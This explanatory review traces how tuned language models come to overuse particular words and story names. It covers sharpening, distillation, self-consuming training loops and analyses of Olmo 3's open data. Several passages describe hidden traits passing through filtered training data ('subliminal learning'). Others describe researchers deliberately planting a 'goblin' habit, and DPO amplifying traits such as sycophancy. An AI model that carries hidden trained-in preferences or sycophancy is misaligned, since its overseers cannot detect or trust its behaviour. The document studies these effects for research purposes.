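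Researchers could test this with open checkpoints. At each place where the tuned model writes "underscore", they could check how the starting model ranks the word against its alternatives. If the word usually ranked first, sharpening might be enough to explain the increase. If it usually ranked fifth or tenth, something else must have raised it to first, such as the example answers in SFT, the raters' taste for a formal style or a quirk of the reward model. The test should use the model after SFT as well as the base model.

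### What sampling temperature can and cannot do

The temperature setting also sharpens or flattens a model's choices, but it acts when the model generates text, after training. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.2 has the same effect on a single choice as a power of 5. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a 51% probability becomes 100% without any further training.

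Low temperature can't be the whole cause of repetitive answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo 3 checkpoints at the same temperature, 0.6, and the tuned versions' answers still varied much less in meaning than the base model's.

Raising the temperature does little once a model assigns a very high probability to one option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o in 200 separate calls to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

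For some requests, the two most likely options differed by 14 or more in log probability, or odds of over a million to one. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

Higher temperatures also even out the probabilities where only a few tokens are suitable. At a temperature of 5, a token that was a millionth as likely as the best one becomes 6% as likely. A model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so the unsuitable ones together would soon outweigh the sensible synonyms. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that tuned models gave similar answers to open-ended requests even at high temperatures. They attribute part of the similarity to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's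 turns from the model's.

The network still seems to contain the alternatives. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the requested proportions in a single answer, it gave them almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with creative writing. They asked for a joke about cars five times and got the same one about a flat tyre each time, but when they asked for several jokes with their probabilities, they got five different ones.

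One of their story examples shows the same change in names. The excerpts from ordinary requests include characters named Mara, Elara and Elias, but none of those names appears in the excerpts from requests for several stories with probabilities. A few selected excerpts can't show how common the names are under either kind of request, but they fit the idea that tuning makes other names less likely without erasing them.

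### Other kinds of training can sharpen too

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like preference tuning, narrows a model's choices. Jang and colleagues measured the total-variation distance between the proportions they requested and those they got, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B, whose developer describes SFT but no RLHF, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Typicality bias in raters' judgements can't directly explain a rise that occurs during SFT.

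Training on a limited number of examples can also create a favourite word where none existed. Suppose people use two synonyms equally often, but one of them happens to make up 60% of the uses in a small sample. A model that copies the sample will repeat itself slightly more than people do. The chance that two of its choices match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, compared with 50% for people. The increase is the same whichever word is more common in the sample. However, such random errors would not make separate companies' models favour the same words.

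But tuning does not always make a model too uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and below 1 means it is more varied than people.

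On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to 1. For programming, Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar the structures of two programs were, and the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of human variety on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes widened the gap. On one survey, the model that had started close to 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered. The variety of the fine-tuned models' programs also moved towards the human level, rising in some cases and falling in others.

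These results show that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model's choices, but they don't rule out sharpening in preference tuning. Skobelev and colleagues note that the pressures from rewards and typicality bias persist however much preference data a developer collects. They measured survey answers and the structure of programs stripped of comments and variable names, so their ratios don't show whether models overuse particular words.

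In their theory, a model given enough examples approaches the variety of the source of those examples. With human survey answers, it approaches the variety found among people. If a developer fine-tunes on another model's answers, the new model should move towards that model's proportions instead.

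## Do models pick up signature words from machine-written training text?

A model trained on another model's text will tend to copy that text's word frequencies, including any overuse of "underscore" or "intricate", even if nobody prefers those words.

Machine-written text reaches new models by three routes. In distillation, a developer uses answers from another developer's model as examples for SFT. In self-distillation, a developer reuses answers from its own earlier models, which is probably how mentions of goblins passed from one ChatGPT model to the next. The third route is pretraining on recent web pages, which include text that people produced with chat models.

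### Learning from another developer's model

Olmo 3's public training data shows how heavily a developer can rely on other models. Karouzos and colleagues name its "teachers", the models that wrote its example answers. The Think line's examples came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and from DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which starts from the SFT-trained Think model, added about 2.2 million examples from sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 Instruct could therefore have picked up words from at least five models, including one from the generation that used "delves" hundreds of times as often as medical authors did.

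Olmo 3 is one of several open models trained on other models' answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that its predecessor, OLMo 2, was trained on answers from GPT-4o, and Dream-7B on answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic and OpenAI now forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers, and both have reported attempts to collect answers for that purpose. Commercial developers rarely say which models wrote their training examples, so we don't know how often they train on other models' answers.

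### What a student copies from its teacher

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two experiments that separate the influence of the example answers from that of the base model. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same ChatGPT dialogues, then trained a classifier to tell which of the two had written an answer. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. The classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. The fine-tuned models' writing evidently depended much more on which model wrote the examples than on the base model.

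It is less clear how much of this resemblance lies in vocabulary. When the researchers stripped out punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words in each answer, a classifier could still tell five commercial chat models apart 88.9% of the time, so word choice differs a lot between models. But accuracy was 91.4% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers, which should have replaced many favourite words, so the models must also differ in content. The researchers ran these checks on the original models, not on the students. The phrases most typical of ChatGPT were ordinary ones such as "certainly", "overall" and "such as".

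The researchers also trained one of these classifiers on five models, excluding Grok, and it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Classifiers trained without Claude or without Gemini likewise attributed most of the missing model's answers to ChatGPT. The developers of these commercial models may have trained them on ChatGPT's text, either deliberately or by using web pages that contained it. However, the classifiers could only choose among the models they were trained on, and similar tuning methods could make models sound alike without any copying.

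In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from a model's writing which other model's answers it had been trained on. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on the answers of one of five open models, and repeated this for several tasks, including summarising medical papers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and comparing overall word counts did hardly better. A classifier using sequences of one to four words was right about 45% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. One using sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, preposition, noun", did slightly better on most tasks.

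The failure of overall word counts is only weak evidence that students don't inherit vocabulary, because very common words and the subject of the text dominate such a comparison. Even at GPT-4o-mini's rate, "underscore" makes up about one word in 700, so a student could match that rate without noticeably raising its overall similarity to the teacher. The better results for short word sequences suggest that students do copy some of a teacher's wording. Counting individual signature words in teachers and students would settle the question more directly.

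### Do inherited habits survive later training?

A habit learned in SFT might disappear during preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues tested whether sentence patterns learned from a teacher model disappear in this way. They replaced each word with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five parts of speech to build a profile of each candidate teacher. They then compared these profiles with the output of 12 public models, which other groups had made by further training two small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

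The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all 12 models, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversational prompts. It correctly did not attribute the original Qwen models to DeepSeek-R1, since they had never learned from it. In 13 other training histories with public checkpoints, the teacher's pattern appeared at SFT and remained detectable at every later stage.

Only two of the 12 models had seen more of DeepSeek-R1's answers in their later training. Later training did not consistently strengthen the pattern, which was stronger than in the distilled parent for seven of the 12 models on one set of prompts and for three on another. Jang and colleagues also found that further SFT on other text can make the original teacher impossible to identify. Their results show that a teacher's style can persist, but because they deliberately removed the words, it is only plausible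 that a tendency to use "underscore" would persist too.

If a teacher model's vocabulary does persist in the student, distillation could explain several patterns in signature words. A student that perfectly imitated GPT-4o-mini's abstracts would use "underscores" about 1,049 times per million words before any preference tuning. Companies with different raters and reward models would come to favour the same words. An old model's vocabulary could also outlast the model, as when a developer trains on GPT-3.5's answers in 2025. And a word would first become common during supervised fine-tuning, as "serendipity" did in OLMo 3.1 32B.

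### When each model trains the next

Copying can at most reproduce a teacher's habit, so the habit grows from one generation to the next only if something else adds to it each time. A simple model shows when the habit levels off and when it keeps growing.

Let r be a word's rate in a model's training text divided by its rate in human text, so that r = 1 means ordinary human use. Suppose the finished model uses the word m times as often as its training text does. If a share s of the next model's training text comes from this model and people wrote the rest, then

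next r = (1 − s) + s × m × r

If s = 0.5, m = 1.5 and the initial text is purely human, r rises from 1 to 1.25, 1.44 and 1.58, and eventually settles at 2. It stays there because the human half of the text contributes 0.5 and the machine-written half contributes 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, which again add up to 2. The finished model uses the word at 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the human rate.

If s × m is below 1, r settles at (1 − s) / (1 − s × m). If it is above 1, the human text can't dilute the overuse fast enough, and r grows without limit.

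| Machine-written share (s) | Multiplier (m) | Training text settles at | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 24% | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 50% | above 2 | no limit | no limit |

If models only copy (m = 1), any regular supply of human text eventually brings the rate back to normal. When half the training text in each round is human-written, a word that starts at 100 times the human rate falls to 50.5 times after one round, 25.8 after two and 13.4 after three. Copying keeps a word overused indefinitely only when all the relevant training text is machine-written. SFT data can be almost entirely machine-written, but pretraining data is not.

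### How large is the multiplier?

A fixed m is a simplification. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out a more general version in which people choose their favourite of K outputs and the next model trains on the chosen ones, mixed with reference data:

next p(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p(x) × H(x)

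Here p(x) is the current model's probability of producing output x, and p_ref(x) is the probability of x in the reference data. H(x) replaces m. It depends on how much people like x compared with the model's other outputs, and it cannot exceed K. If people choose between two answers, for instance, one round of selection can at most double an answer's probability.

Suppose raters weakly prefer answers containing some rare word, choosing them 52.4% of the time, the figure from Juzek and Ward's second experiment. Almost every answer with the word competes against one without it, so the word appears in chosen answers 52.4/50, or 1.048, times as often as in all answers. If the training data contained no human text, the word's rate would double in about 15 rounds. The rate could grow without limit only if human text made up less than about 5% of the data. The multiplier also shrinks as the word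 spreads, because raters more often choose between two answers that both contain it.

Choosing among more answers speeds this up, but only to a point. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when people choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with a β of 1/t. With that many outputs, it would take about 35 rounds for the 52.4% preference to make a word 29 times as common. A single run of preference tuning could do the same at a β of about 0.0285. Reusing popular answers therefore produces heavy overuse slowly, unless the developer also applies preference tuning to each new model.

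In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that seeing a model's outputs gradually changes what users like. They show that when a model trains only on outputs that users selected, whichever option has an early advantage eventually takes over. With a large enough share of reference data, the outcome is instead the same regardless of the starting point. Raters could come to like "underscore" because they see it so often, but the backlash against "delve" suggests that familiarity can also put people off.

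### What happens when researchers run the loop

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow when models train on their predecessors' answers. They gave small models one of seven traits, such as a mystical tone, superstitious optimism or sycophancy. In each cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They added no new human text, so s was 1 and lasting growth would have required m above 1.

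The traits mostly held steady or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made the results more stable, and the mystical tone could last for at least 20 cycles without growing. To roughly imitate pretraining on the web, the researchers also had base models write documents and learn from them. A trait rose by 15 points or more in only 12 of those 270 runs. When a trait grew in either setting, the model usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing little but lucky emojis.

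DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When they continued training the same model, traits reliably grew and in some runs became extreme. When they restarted from the original model each time, the traits mostly stopped growing. But the experiment was designed to always favor the newer answers.

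These results suggest that m is usually close to or below 1 for plain imitation, and can exceed 1 when a developer keeps tuning one model on preferences that favour its recent answers. However, they concern personas and beliefs rather than word use, and a score out of 100 can hide large changes in how often a model uses a single word.

### Machine-written pages on the web

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a report on a 15-trillion-token dataset made from this archive, tracked seven expressions that ChatGPT uses often: "delve", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "dive into", "certainly!", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl, then rose steeply. Some of the rise could come from people writing about ChatGPT and quoting it, but the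 timing fits a growing amount of machine-written text.

Counting particular words soon becomes an unreliable way to measure machine-written text. In the MDPI articles that Thelwall and Kousha examined, "delve" was already becoming rarer in 2025 while most other suspect terms were still spreading. Someone who tracked only "delve" would conclude that authors were using chat models less.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied AI detectors to 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated the detectors' error rates from labelled texts and from pages that predate chat models, then corrected for those errors. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by a model. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then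 until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

That 24% is a share of pages, not words, and some of those pages contain text that a model only edited. Developers also don't sample the web evenly. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, and it was lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com. A quality filter that favours established sites would remove some of the machine-written text. The DCLM filter, which selects pages resembling GPT-4's conversations, might increase its share.

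Academic papers also contain these words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of open-access papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024. A developer that collects academic PDFs for their quality, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, would add more of these words to its training data with each new year of papers.

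Even a modest share of machine-written text could change what a base model learns. If chat models wrote 24% of the words in its training text and used "underscore" ten times as often as people do, the word's average rate would be 0.76 + 0.24 × 10, or about three times the human rate. At the 170-fold overuse that Juzek and Ward measured in GPT-4o-mini's abstracts, the average would be about 42 times the human rate, though few web pages are abstracts.

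So far, base models show little sign of picking up signature words from machine-written text. The base version of Llama 3.2 used "underscore" less than human authors did, and the base Llama 3 models stayed close to human rates for most words. Developers trained these models when machine-written text was much rarer than it is now, so we can't infer from them what base models trained on the web of 2026 would write.

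The FineWeb developers came close to testing the effect of newer text directly. They trained 192 small base models, two per crawl, on 27 billion tokens each. Some of the most recent crawls produced the best scores on standard tests, so machine-written text did not seem to do much harm, but the developers did not compare the models' vocabulary. A further test could have models trained on crawls from before and after late 2022 continue the same human-written texts. Counting "delve" and "underscore" in the continuations would show whether training on the newer pages makes models use those words more often.

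The compounding formula shows that machine-written web text could strengthen a model's habit of overusing a word, which is a reason to watch for this effect. Llama 3.2's instruct version used "underscore" eight or nine times as often as people did. If tuning multiplied the word's rate that much in every generation, growth would become unlimited once machine-written text made up about 12% of the training data. Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that the machine-written share of web pages passed this level in 2025. In practice, growth would have a limit, because tuning can't keep multiplying a word's rate once the word has displaced its alternatives. Developers can also filter the pages or penalise the word.

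### Can a habit pass through text that doesn't contain the word?

Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that deleting every training example that contains an overused word does not always stop a model from inheriting the overuse. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often came to share the preference.

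Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models, but its strength varied widely. When a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, it named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. For some animals, including the elephant and the tiger, Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite.

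The method of fine-tuning also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect when they used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student that was trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

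Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an exception. In all eight conditions tested, students with a different base model picked up the trait at least as well as students that shared the teacher's base. The trait even passed to a student with a different architecture and different pretraining data, though that student divided text into the same tokens as the teacher. Whether models must share a base therefore seems to depend on how the trait is transmitted.

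In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment for ten generations to see whether a hidden trait lasts. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, whereas the untreated model never did in 300 answers. The habit faded slowly, but the researchers had picked two of the three teachers partly because most of the number lists those teachers produced passed the filter. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed traces of the preference.

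A preference for owls is more like a preference for naming a hero Elias than a tendency to write "underscore" instead of "highlight". Subliminal learning might undermine a filter when a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the teacher's base model. It is unlikely to explain how signature words spread between companies, because their base models usually differ. Ordinary imitation doesn't require a shared base model, since unfiltered answers contain the words themselves.

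### Where did the first habit come from?

Inheritance can explain why a favourite word spreads and lasts, but some model must have overused the word first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when the web still contained very little machine-written text, so the earliest version can't have learned to overuse "delves" from machine-written pages. Its SFT examples may have included answers from OpenAI's earlier models, but then we would have to explain why those models favoured the word.

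The overlap in vocabulary between Meta's and OpenAI's models doesn't settle how much inheritance matters either, because similar raters or reward models could also produce it. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on human answers and another on ChatGPT's answers to the same requests, then give both the same preference tuning. If only the second copy overused "underscore" afterward, ChatGPT's answers would be the source. If both did, preference tuning could cause the overuse without machine-written examples. The base model should date from before late 2022, because a later one might already have picked up the overuse in pretraining.

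The first habit could also have begun by accident. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch under nearly identical settings still write in recognisably different ways, and that changing the order of the training data can be enough to cause this. Such an accident could give one model a slight preference for one of many interchangeable names. Sharpening could then strengthen that preference, and distillation could pass it on to other companies' models. This would explain "Elias" quite well but the focal words less well, because random differences between models should favour plain words as often as formal ones.

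## Can a verbal habit be traced to particular training examples?

If a model learned a name like "Elias" from its training text, anyone with access to that text should be able to find the stories that contain it. Commercial developers keep their data private, but Olmo 3's training data is public, including the post-training datasets, which Ettinger and colleagues named Dolci.

Comparing checkpoints shows when a word became common, but researchers can run stronger tests if the training data are open. They can count the word in the text used at each stage. If it is too rare there to explain the habit, the model can't simply have copied it, but a high count shows only that the model had a chance to learn the word. Researchers can also predict from the data which habits training will strengthen, then train the model and check, though a correct prediction may rest on something that is only correlated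 with the cause. The strongest test is to alter the examples and train again, because the altered examples are the only planned difference between the two models.

Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, describes how this helped Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Goodfire's researchers could change one part of the training at a time and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints to test which parts mattered.

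### Counting the lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno searched the open data for the source of the story words. Their 20,000 stories came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and Olmo's 7B Think model. Each model answered each of five versions of "Write a story" 1,000 times. A language model picked out the characters' names, their jobs and the settings, and a statistical procedure separated the 11 core words, which are the most widespread, from the rest. At least one core word appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

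Hamilton and Mimno then trained a classifier to find fiction in Olmo 3's training data. It identified 78,958 stories in the data used after pretraining. The table gives the rates of seven core words, in occurrences per million.

| Word | All four models | Olmo 7B Think | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
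| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 272 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| librarian | 68 | 304 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The other three models learned from different data, so the fairest comparison is between Olmo's stories and its own training text. "Elias" appears 17 times as often in Olmo's stories as in its post-training fiction, "Elara" 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training passages that a classifier labelled as fiction, or just under 4%, contain any core word. In a test, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else, but excluding a quarter of the 78,958 would raise the share only to about 5%. The raw frequency of these words in the training data doesn't explain the habit.

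Olmo probably learned the name "Elara" from text written by other models. In the count, the name is practically absent from the novels and rare in the pretraining fiction, but it appears 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, much of which other models wrote.

The frequencies of the three names also look sharpened. In the post-training fiction, "Elara" is 2.0 times as common as "Elias", which is 2.4 times as common as "Mara". In Olmo's stories, these ratios are 7.4 and 10.5. Raising the data's ratios to a power of about 2.7, as sharpening would, gives roughly those values. However, three names are too few to establish a rule, and the jobs don't follow it. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training fiction but less than half as common in Olmo's stories.

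### The rising share in later stages

Stories with core words make up a larger share of the data in each successive stage.

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts in the third column add up to 3,010, slightly below the total of 3,053 that Hamilton and Mimno report.)

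We would expect this rise if lighthouse stories tend to win comparisons, because DPO would then make them more likely, and sharpening could make them more frequent still. This could happen even if no human rater preferred lighthouses. In part of Olmo 3's preference data, a large Qwen model's answers are always marked as better than a small one's. If the large model wrote about Elara more often than the small one, DPO would make Olmo write about her more often too.

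But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, and DPO learns from the difference between the two answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain a core word, the pairs may not favour these words at all. If only 4% do, the pairs probably favour them. The rejected answers are public too, so researchers could settle this by counting the core words in them, without training anything.

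The rise could also come from the mix of requests. About three-quarters of the post-training stories come from data derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 2.6% of those stories contain a core word. Among stories from a set of tasks that impose several constraints on the answer, the share is 20.4%. The share therefore varies more between sources than between training stages. The reinforcement learning figure is especially hard to interpret because at that stage Olmo learned from its own scored answers, not necessarily by imitating the stories in the dataset.

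### How a few thousand stories could be enough

The 4% figure may understate how often Olmo's training data used these words in response to prompts like "Write a story", which leave the choice of hero to the model. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or American cartoons, and a request for a story about a cartoon character already supplies the hero.

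Suppose only 5,000 of the 78,958 stories answered open requests of this kind, and 3,000 of those contained a core word. Then 60% of the relevant examples would be lighthouse stories or something close to them, and plain imitation would explain much of the habit. The 5,000 and 3,000 are invented, since Hamilton and Mimno did not sort the stories by type of request. Their count therefore rules out imitation of post-training fiction as a whole, but not imitation of the stories written for requests like theirs.

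Hamilton and Mimno also conjecture that alignment may teach models to avoid the copyrighted characters or adult material that many of the post-training stories contain. That would leave the safest stories, including those about lighthouse keepers. They leave this conjecture to future work. It could explain why cartoon characters disappear, but it doesn't explain why models choose Elias, since harmless stories can be about plenty of other people.

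They also did not retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories, so we don't know whether the habit depends on them. The experiment is possible, though, because Olmo has the same habit as the commercial models. By contrast, most of the open checkpoints in *Not X, but When* rarely used the Mandarin construction it examines.

### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before running it. They studied Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs using the internal activity of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already gone through SFT.

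They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find what raters reward. This one broke the model's internal activity down into about 65,000 features, each of which responds to some recurring property of text. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters, which cover things like refusals, formatting and religious topics. They then gave each cluster a score for every pair of answers:

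score = (features present only in the preferred answer − features present only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. If a cluster has ten features, with four present only in the preferred answer and one present only in the rejected answer, the score is (4 − 1) / 10, or 0.3.

Preferred answers may be longer, which would give many clusters a positive score. To account for this, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject, ignoring which answer was preferred, and compared each cluster's average score inside a group with its average elsewhere. They also split the data in half and repeated the calculation on each half. By default, Goodfire's public viewer for the results shows only signals that have the same direction in both halves.

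Finally, they ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). A second method, which started from particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behaviour much.

This is stronger evidence than a count, because the prediction could have failed. But the method does not yet identify preferences for single words, so, like Movva and colleagues' method, it could miss a preference for "underscore" over "highlight". The researchers also tested the model on prompts from Dolci itself, so the 90% may not hold for other requests.

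The method did find narrow habits that nobody had thought to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene, and the rejected answers were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. A small group of preference pairs can evidently teach a very specific kind of story when the preferred answers consistently differ from the rejected ones. It is unknown whether Dolci's lighthouse stories show such a difference.

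### Planting the word "goblin"

Bhalla and colleagues also created a verbal habit on purpose, so that they would know its cause. They named it "Goblin Weave", a reference to OpenAI's trouble with the word "goblin". They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite about 87,000 of the SFT answers to mention goblins, and to write 13,680 new preference pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned them. These examples made up roughly 5% of each dataset.

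The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of test questions, mostly about reasoning and mathematics. A model that merely copied its training examples would have mentioned them in about 5% of its answers, so training made the word about ten times as common as the data would suggest. In one answer to another set of prompts, the model explained the lung disease sarcoidosis as a gathering of sneaky goblins.

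This shows directly that a small minority of examples can make a model use a word very often. However, the planted pairs gave an unusually clear signal because the goblins were always in the preferred answer, while natural words presumably appear in both preferred and rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues also had to plant the word in the SFT data, because DPO alone could teach it only with settings that damaged the model's general abilities.

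The number of examples needed can be much larger. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes an attempt to train a small OLMo 2 model with DPO to adapt to users who write in African American English or Singlish. The researchers added between 1,000 and 60,000 pairs to a set of 120,000. Only the largest addition had a clear effect, and that effect varied widely between training runs.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried four ways of stopping the model from learning about goblins during DPO:

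- Token filtering removes the goblin passages from the text that the model learns from.
- Reward shaping subtracts points from an answer according to how strongly it expresses the habit.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards goblins during training, so that it has less need to learn the habit itself.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model learns to mention them when asked.

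All four methods greatly reduced mentions of goblins. Token filtering suited the goblin habit better than broader habits such as cheerfulness, because it consists of particular words.

Goodfire presents the experiment as proof that its method can find and fix a known problem. The evidence for fixing is stronger than the evidence for finding, because the researchers already knew what to look for when they built their goblin detector from examples that GPT-4.1-mini had written with and without goblins. Planted habits may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method and the way researchers generate the data affect how easily they can read a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity.

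The same study suggests that related habits may be hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one formatting feature, such as bold type, others, such as em dashes and emojis, often declined too. If "underscore" and "intricate" also belong to a shared style, removing the training examples for one word could make the model use the other less, and we might wrongly conclude that those examples had taught both words separately.

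### Retraining without a natural phrase

The clearest test of an unintended verbal habit comes from Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2. It often ends solutions to mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that it adds the phrase when a problem has two labelled parts. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 SFT examples, and in 93% of the examples with the two-part layout.

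They trained models on different numbers of these examples, with and without the phrase. When they removed it from all of them, the model never used it in answers to two-part problems. Adding more two-part examples without the phrase also made the phrase less common. The habit therefore came from those SFT examples, not from pretraining.

This is better evidence of a cause than either the lighthouse count or Goodfire's predictions, but it explains an easier case. The model saw the phrase in 93% of the relevant examples, so imitation was enough. The case also shows how an overall share can mislead. The phrase appears in only about 11% of all the SFT examples, which would not explain why a model used it in nearly every answer to a two-part problem. The lighthouse stories might have a similar explanation if they were concentrated among answers to open requests.

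A word can also be common in the training data without becoming a signature word. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in the requests of a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues found that the model learned to respond to such formal language with computer code, even when nobody had asked for any. Word counts in training data therefore have to separate the users' text from the answers.

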